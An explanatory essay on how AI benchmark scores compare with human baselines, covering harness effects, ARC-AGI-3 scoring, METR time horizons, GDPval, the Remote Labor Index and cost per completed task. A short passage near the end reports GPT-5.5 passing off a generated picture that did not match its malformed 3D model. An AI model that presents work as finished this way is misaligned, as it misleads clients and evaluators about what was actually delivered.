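Whether AI systems or people score higher on a task can depend on how much time they have. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both sides had two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

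The "four times" figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the scale gave zero points for the code that everyone started with, so a person who spent most of the two hours understanding that code would score close to zero. The models in the study are long outdated, and newer ones can keep working productively for much longer. But a single time limit will still hide the difference between any two competitors when one starts faster and the other improves for longer.

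The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a system has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt. Over three attempts, it will succeed 87.5% of the time if only the best one counts, but 12.5% of the time if all three have to work. A mathematician looking for a proof needs only one success, if she can recognise it. A company that wants software to process its invoices can't keep the best of three results unless somebody checks them all.

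*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) scores repeated attempts strictly. A model has to build an AI agent for a business task, such as checking invoices against contracts. It does this three times from scratch, and each test case gets the lowest of the three agents' scores. If any of the agents doesn't work at all, the model gets zero for the whole task. A human baseline that gave each person a single attempt would need adjusting before it could be compared with such a score.

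### Books, tools and instructions

In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) that an AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases far better than doctors. They turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or the AI system starts with a short description, asks questions and orders tests. The AI system used OpenAI's o3 to play several doctors working together. It got 80% of the cases right, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The 21 doctors, all generalists from the United States and Britain, averaged 20%.

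The doctors couldn't use search engines, reference works or AI, or consult colleagues. The ban on searching made sense because the cases had been published and a doctor could have found the answer online. But it disadvantages a doctor much more than a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of medical text. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally read up on the symptoms or refer the patient to a specialist. The study is good evidence that the system beats generalists working from memory. It is unclear how far it would beat them in their normal practice, where the gap could well be much smaller.

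An AI system's score also depends on the conditions it is tested under. Evaluators run a model inside a *harness* (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The Decoder reports an analysis by Epoch AI in which changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Settings matter even without tools. One model scored from 74% to 80% on a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration.

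Srivastava and colleagues found a larger effect. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in their own harness and 33.3% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Their harness limited time and turns, but those limits didn't apply in Codex, so part of the gain may come from doing more work. The researchers doubt that this explains all of it. Developers tune their models to the tools in their own harnesses, and the researchers' harness sometimes lost details when passing work between parts of the program. Models don't always score higher in their developer's harness, however. In one setting, Claude Opus 5 used about as much text in both harnesses but scored 55.7% in the researchers' and 51.7% in Anthropic's.

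### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, avoids some of AlphaStar's problems by design. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, which get harder. The game waits for the player to move, so fast reflexes don't help.

ARC Prize compares people and AI systems by how many actions they need, where an action is a key press or click that the player submits to the game. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and neither do tool calls that a model makes between moves. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this is an "opinionated" choice, since one could also measure time, computing power or data. The main advantages of counting actions are that it penalises systems for blindly trying everything and that it works the same way for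 people and machines.

*VISTA* (2026) writes out the official scoring rule. The score for a completed level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI system took, and $h$ is the median number for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game (the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people). A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero.

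Suppose the median person takes 40 actions. A system that also takes 40 scores 100%. If it takes 80, it scores 25%, and if it takes 400, it scores 1%. A system that takes 37 actions reaches the maximum score of 115%, so finishing in 20 earns no further credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the squared ratio heavily penalizes unguided exploration, although exploring is the only way to learn the rules.

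Later levels count for more. In a game of $n$ levels of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right)$$

For six levels, the weights add up to 21. A system that completes the first four at exactly the human pace and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or about 48%. Completing those four levels faster wouldn't raise the score, because the first term limits it. If the system finishes all six levels, extra credit from fast levels can make up for slow ones, but the total can't exceed 100%.

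The average person would therefore score below 100%. If one person finishes our level in 20 actions and another in 60, they take 40 actions on average, but their scores of 115% and 44% average about 80%. People who give up lose more points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the formula would lead us to expect a figure well below 100%.

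The human testers' pay might also have affected the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they worked on much the same terms as the ARC-AGI-2 testers, with a bonus for each game they completed. These terms rewarded finishing quickly, but not using fewer actions. People who expected to be charged for every action might have stopped to think more often and needed fewer of them.

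### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

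In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra keep its hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. Astra's headline scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Both scores come from the 55 semi-private games, which, according to *Schema* (2026), ARC Prize reserves for tests it runs itself.

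The headline scores also differ in how much reasoning Astra was set to do. ARC Prize's full results allow a cleaner comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness changes Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 45 at high effort. How much Astra reasons before each move hardly affects its score with the Provider Adapter, but affects it a lot with the Standard harness. More reasoning doesn't always help there, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning the model writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't say whether this is the reason.

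Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The Standard harness seems the better choice for comparing one developer's model with another's, and ARC Prize keeps it for that purpose. It is less clear which harness is better for comparing models with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter. An argument for using the Provider Adapter is that people don't forget their reasoning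 every time they press a key, so a harness that erases it imposes a handicap that no human tester had. ARC Prize replies that a truly general AI should be able to decide what to write down, and should succeed in the Standard harness too.

Neither harness reproduces the testers' situation. The testers had no scratch pad, while even the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes. They also saw coloured pictures, whereas OpenAI's models got the grid as text. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Running these programs didn't count as actions under the scoring rule. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with the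 human baseline.

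## Human working time as a unit of AI capability

Human working time is one possible unit for comparing tasks as different as a maze game and a database bug. If a skilled programmer needs two hours to fix the bug, it counts as a two-hour task, like any other task that takes a skilled person two hours. Counting actions works in ARC-AGI-3 because people and AI systems make the same moves in the same games, but fixing a bug and playing a maze game have no moves in common. Percentage scores aren't comparable across benchmarks either, since 75% on an easy benchmark may be a smaller achievement than 40% on a hard one.

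METR's best-known measure of AI progress is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025.

### From timing people to fitting a curve

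Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

To find these times, METR hired baseliners with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same software environment as the AI systems and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR's own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, using a web app that timed them more precisely.

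A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow people, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary average does. The exceptions are the RE-Bench problems, which all count as eight-hour tasks. A model passes one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

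The model then attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study), and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$. For each model, METR fits the 50% horizon $h$, where $p(h)=1/2$, and $\beta$, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are near-copies of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of $n$ similar ones a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

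Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the slope. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so $\beta=\ln 4/\ln(289/27)$, or about 0.58. The formula then produces a horizon for any other success rate:

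| Success rate | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The 99% figure shows how fragile the formula is, and it doesn't measure anything. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that nobody can fit a 99% horizon without a much larger and better benchmark. He thought it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

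The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on easy tasks also affect its estimated horizon on hard ones. Alexander Barry showed this in an analysis for METR in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, although it occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. Barry changed its results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops below 50% at a longer task length.

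Barry tried about a dozen other reasonable curves and methods. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about one and a half times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one. A version in which all models share the same slope best predicted the results that Barry had held back from the fit.

### What a five-hour horizon means

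Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A program could also run all night and still have a horizon of a few minutes.

A long task also has to be more than a collection of independent short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

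A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that a model has an even chance on each task, or that it always completes half of them and never the other half. In practice, models fall somewhere between the two. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, and GPT-5 can complete at most about two-thirds of these tasks however many attempts it gets.

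Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If a model's attempts at a task were independent and succeeded with the probability the fitted curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are.

The horizon also isn't the length of job that one can safely delegate. An employer who gave Opus 4.5 a set of five-hour tasks could expect it to fail about half of them. That may be acceptable if wrong answers are obvious and have no consequences. But Kwa points out that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail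 in more complicated ways, so each failure may take longer to fix.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and none involve working with other people. Very few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR later found that AI systems did substantially worse when evaluators judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

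### How long does the task really take people?

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR left the failures out when it calculated task lengths.

Suppose five people try a task. Two finish in four hours, and three give up after eight. METR's method rates it as a four-hour task. But most of the people worked longer than that without finishing, so a typical professional might need ten hours or more, or might never finish. If the task would really take a typical professional ten hours, the four-hour rating understates the ability of a model that completes it.

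Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it is worst for the longest tasks, many of which fewer than half of the baseliners completed. They dropped the failures because collecting enough attempts to work out how people's chances of success grow with time would have been impractical, and because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise. The pay added to this problem because people could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task, as the ARC testers could.

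Baseliners also take longer than the people who normally do the job because they know less about it, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

In a small experiment with METR's own software, the measured length of a task depended heavily on who did it. The software's maintainers fixed several real issues, and then outside contractors tried to fix the same ones and took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made about 30 attempts at it between them and never fully succeeded. Because o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, this failure is surprising if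 the job counts as a 5-minute task, but about what the curve would predict if it counts as a 93-minute one.

The models' results on the other faults also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This is weak evidence because there were so few faults, but it is consistent with METR's advice to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might do it in 20 minutes. A company with a long-serving expert should therefore draw different conclusions from the same horizon than one that would have to hire a stranger.

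The two biases may not cancel out. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look too short, and this bias matters most for long tasks. A lack of context makes tasks look too long, by an amount that depends on how unfamiliar the job is.

METR has no reliable human times for many of its tasks. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times at 29% across the whole set. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, the range that the best models have now reached.

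Barry worked out how noisy the human times are by comparing different people on the same task, and by checking experts' estimates against later measurements. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

Random errors like these don't simply average out. The tasks with the longest time estimates are there partly because someone overestimated them, so models that complete them get credit for more work than they have done. Barry estimated that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but he put little trust in the number. When he added as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

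Even with perfect timings, a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train a model on them. When Barry removed the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the set's five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these five. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. In that case its score is legitimate, but its horizon would have been much shorter if METR had chosen five different problems.

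### Is a longer task a harder one?

Human time is a good unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats human time as a common measure for very different kinds of work, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. But it notes that some spatial reasoning problems are easy for people and hard for AI, and that AI systems can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time.

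Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. When METR repeated its measurements in other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on such tasks. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A stated horizon is therefore incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

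In some fields, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, so a time horizon has little meaning. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relation for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs. One would expect expensive jobs to take longer and models to succeed at them less often, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why that pattern fails there.

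Nguyen and Fithian looked for similar problems within METR's own tasks. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. They then compared each task's estimated difficulty, which depended mostly on which models could do it, with its human time.

Over most of the range, tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time a human needs, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the difficulty hardly rises. A model that can do 3-minute software tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, while getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. The two jumps look the same size on METR's chart because both multiply the horizon by ten.

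By allowing for this flat stretch, Nguyen and Fithian made better predictions than METR's method did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

They also noticed that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of the models' general ability almost exactly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore measure the models' software ability well even where the unit of minutes is misleading. They also warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again among tasks longer than a day, and there are no data yet to show whether it does.

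### Comparing reliability curves

The 50% standard is somewhat arbitrary, since people don't complete every task either. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for METR's baseliners in the same way as for the models and got about 1.5 hours. They had expected around eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think 1.5 hours is artificially low, largely because the pay encouraged people to give up early. Taken at face value, it would put the skilled professionals METR hired below o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes.

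One proposal is to compare the model's and people's reliability curves directly instead of using a fixed success rate. The horizon would be the longest task on which the model is at least as likely to succeed as a person. The advantage is that if people complete only 20% of the very longest tasks, a model that completes 30% of them would count as doing better than people, even though it falls well short of 50%.

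Suppose the model's curve is steeper than the human one, so that the model does better on short tasks and people do better on long ones. The curves then cross at the length $t^*$ given by

$$\ln t^*=\frac{\beta_M\ln h_M-\beta_P\ln h_P}{\beta_M-\beta_P}$$

where $M$ stands for the model and $P$ for people. The bottom of the fraction is the difference between the two slopes. When the slopes are similar, this difference is close to zero, and a small error in either slope changes the answer enormously.

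We can try this with the original figures for Opus 4.5 and some invented slopes for people:

| People's 50% horizon | People's slope | Opus 4.5 does better on tasks up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 0.5 | about 4,700 hours |
| 1.5 hours | 0.4 | about 60 hours |
| 8 hours | 0.4 | about 1.6 hours |

In the first row, the model outperforms people on any task shorter than about two years of full-time work. In the last row, people begin to outperform the model at a task length of less than a morning. Only the assumptions about people differ between the two rows. If people's slope were as steep as the model's and their 50% horizon were still 1.5 hours, the curves would never cross and the model would do better at every task length.

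The comparison depends on the data that METR trusts least. METR excludes failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, but a human reliability curve has to include them, along with attempts that people abandoned because another task paid better. The proposal would be much more useful with a new group of baseliners who had a good reason to keep going.

### The trend and the single values

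Nguyen and Fithian cite several critics of METR's chart, including Nathan Witkin, who published *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026. They say many of these critics question whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number per model is enough, or whether human time means the same thing from task to task.

Kwa replied to METR's critics in the same month, without naming Witkin. He conceded that the estimates for individual models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he defended the trend, in which the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

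The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because many errors affect all the models alike. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this by extrapolating from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one working month, or 167 hours, which takes about eight doublings. At one doubling every 218 days, that is 4.8 years. If every horizon were half as long, the date would be only 0.6 years later. If each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

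This is a good reply to concerns about errors that are the same for every model, but it doesn't cover errors that grow with task length. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of the long tasks have no measured human times. If METR consistently overestimates those times, the newest models' horizons will be too long while older models' horizons stay about right, and growth will look faster than it is. But the effect may be moderate. If the estimates doubled the newest horizons, a true doubling time of about 100 days over two years would look like 89 days.

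New tasks have changed the recent trend. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, rose by 55% for GPT-5, and went from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The doubling time since the start of 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but both versions of that trend use the same starting points because METR hadn't retested the three oldest models. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The revised estimates still support rapid exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. It is less clear how much the growth has sped up.

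METR is now running out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, a difference that would take more than a year of growth at one doubling every 89 days. The two higher values also depend on extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take people about 30 hours.

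Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that the chart ends with Mythos in May. They think it would be difficult to extend the method beyond 30-hour tasks.

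## Work, price and energy per unit of output

The time a task takes people can indicate how capable a model is, but it doesn't measure what the model's work costs. To calculate that cost, a buyer has to divide total spending, including spending on failed attempts and checking, by the number of usable results. The same calculation works for hours of effort or grams of carbon dioxide.

The comparison is fair only if a "result" means the same thing for the person and the AI system. A page from a language model may be a first draft, while a professional writer's page is often a third draft. Software companies often count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting, but one may correct a typo and another may add a payment system. A "solved problem" can mean a correct final answer in one study and a complete proof in another. If the AI system's units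 are smaller or less finished than the person's, the AI will look cheaper than it is, even if someone measures its costs accurately.

### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks address part of this problem by using work that people do for pay. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the human's deliverable with the AI's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

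The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the experts 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Graders preferred that model's work in 60% of comparisons and the expert's in 26%, and rated the other 14% as ties. They may sometimes have recognized the AI's work, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

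*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do freelance work that a client would accept. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The freelancers reported spending 28.9 hours per project on average, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median was $200. For each project, three evaluators look at the brief, the freelancer's result and the AI's result. They vote on whether the AI's result satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

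The best AI agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026 the rate was 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The center is a non-profit that runs the index with the data company Scale AI.)

### Why 74% and 16% can both be right

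GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the RLI projects, so differences between the models don't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. Its higher reasoning setting on GDPval probably helped, but is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the results are usually text or office files. RLI's evaluators have to be able to judge a project by looking at it or listening to it, so the index contains a lot of 3D modelling, video and design, which are harder for current models. Brand and Burnham also point out that RLI projects take people longer. That is probably a smaller factor, because the Center for AI Safety found that models complete RLI's long projects at least as often as its short ones. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled professional and still defeats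 the models, while some digital art that would take a person hours takes them minutes. (The center therefore decided against calculating time horizons from these projects.)

Early RLI tests also gave the models only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. The budget had risen from the $30 per project given in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the improvement from 2.5% to 15.8% must therefore come from these changes rather than better models.

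The two percentages also have different human reference points. An expert as good as GDPval's would win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. RLI compares each AI result with a freelancer's finished, screened work. It has no equivalent human figure because it doesn't include a second freelancer's attempt at the same brief. A second freelancer would surely fail to match the first sometimes, so the human score would be below 100%, perhaps well below.

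Work that loses on GDPval can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred the AI's version. A client with a tight budget might accept many of the losing deliverables.

Counting dollars instead of projects changes the RLI results too. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% versus 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 versus $858).

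Neither benchmark tests a whole job, because both give the AI system complete instructions at the start and leave out work that requires talking to clients or colleagues. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out the missing context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, for which a model has to find the context itself. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a rubric that gives credit for parts of a task, but someone still has to finish a report that meets only two-thirds of the requirements.

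### The cost of a completed task

GDPval also shows how much a cost comparison depends on what it includes. An expert's work on a task costs $361 on average, while GPT-5's costs less than a dollar, so the model looks 474 times cheaper. But someone has to check the AI's work, and an expert has to do the task if the result isn't good enough. If the expert tries the model once, the expected cost is

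$$C=M+R+(1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ is the cost of the review, $H$ is the cost of having the expert do the task, and $w$ is the chance that the model's work is good enough. The review takes 109 minutes and costs $86. GPT-5 beat the expert 39% of the time, so the expected cost is about $307, and the saving shrinks from 474 times to 1.18 times. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected cost is $(M+R)/w$, or about $222, which is 1.63 times cheaper than the expert alone.

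Using the model saves money only if $wH$ is greater than $M+R$, which here means a success rate above 24%. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work more expensive, even though its fee was 5,172 times lower than the expert's. Even a free model that never failed would make the work only 4.2 times cheaper if checking each result still cost $86.

This calculation is unfair to the AI because it treats ties as failures and counts the cost of reviewing the AI's work but not the expert's, although many companies would check both. If we add an $86 review to the expert's work, GPT-5's saving from a single try rises to 1.24 times. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. The saving from a single try is $54 per task, so it would disappear if one task in a hundred led to an unnoticed mistake that cost $5,400.

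If Fable 5 used its full $150 spending limit on every RLI project and completed 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing alone, more than the average freelancer charged. The same rough calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8. The true figures are lower because the center set the limits so that most projects would finish within them, and a sensible client wouldn't give an AI system projects it was bound to fail. But the benchmark's own measure overstates the savings, because it uses the lower of the human and AI prices for each project the AI completes and leaves out the cost of its failed attempts. A client could save that much only by knowing in advance which projects the AI would complete.

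It is hard to make checking the work cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older AI models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. One project required a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make a good-looking picture that didn't show the model at all. Someone who looked only at the picture would have counted the work as finished.

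Price lists are an even worse guide to the cost of a task. Developers charge by the token (a fragment of text), and GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. This compares two AI systems on attempted benchmark tasks, so a buyer would still have to add the cost of review and failures.

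### More code, but how much more software?

Studies of programmers show that results can change with the unit of output, even when the people stay the same. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling output. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, they produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before.

The study found little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this encourages. The number of files and commits (saved sets of changes) per pull request stayed the same, and the number of lines changed per developer rose even faster than the number of pull requests, to about 2.2 times the earlier level. Output rose when each developer started using AI and changed only slightly when the company announced the target. This is good evidence that the developers produced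 more code, but not that the code was worth more, because AI makes long code as easy to write as short code.

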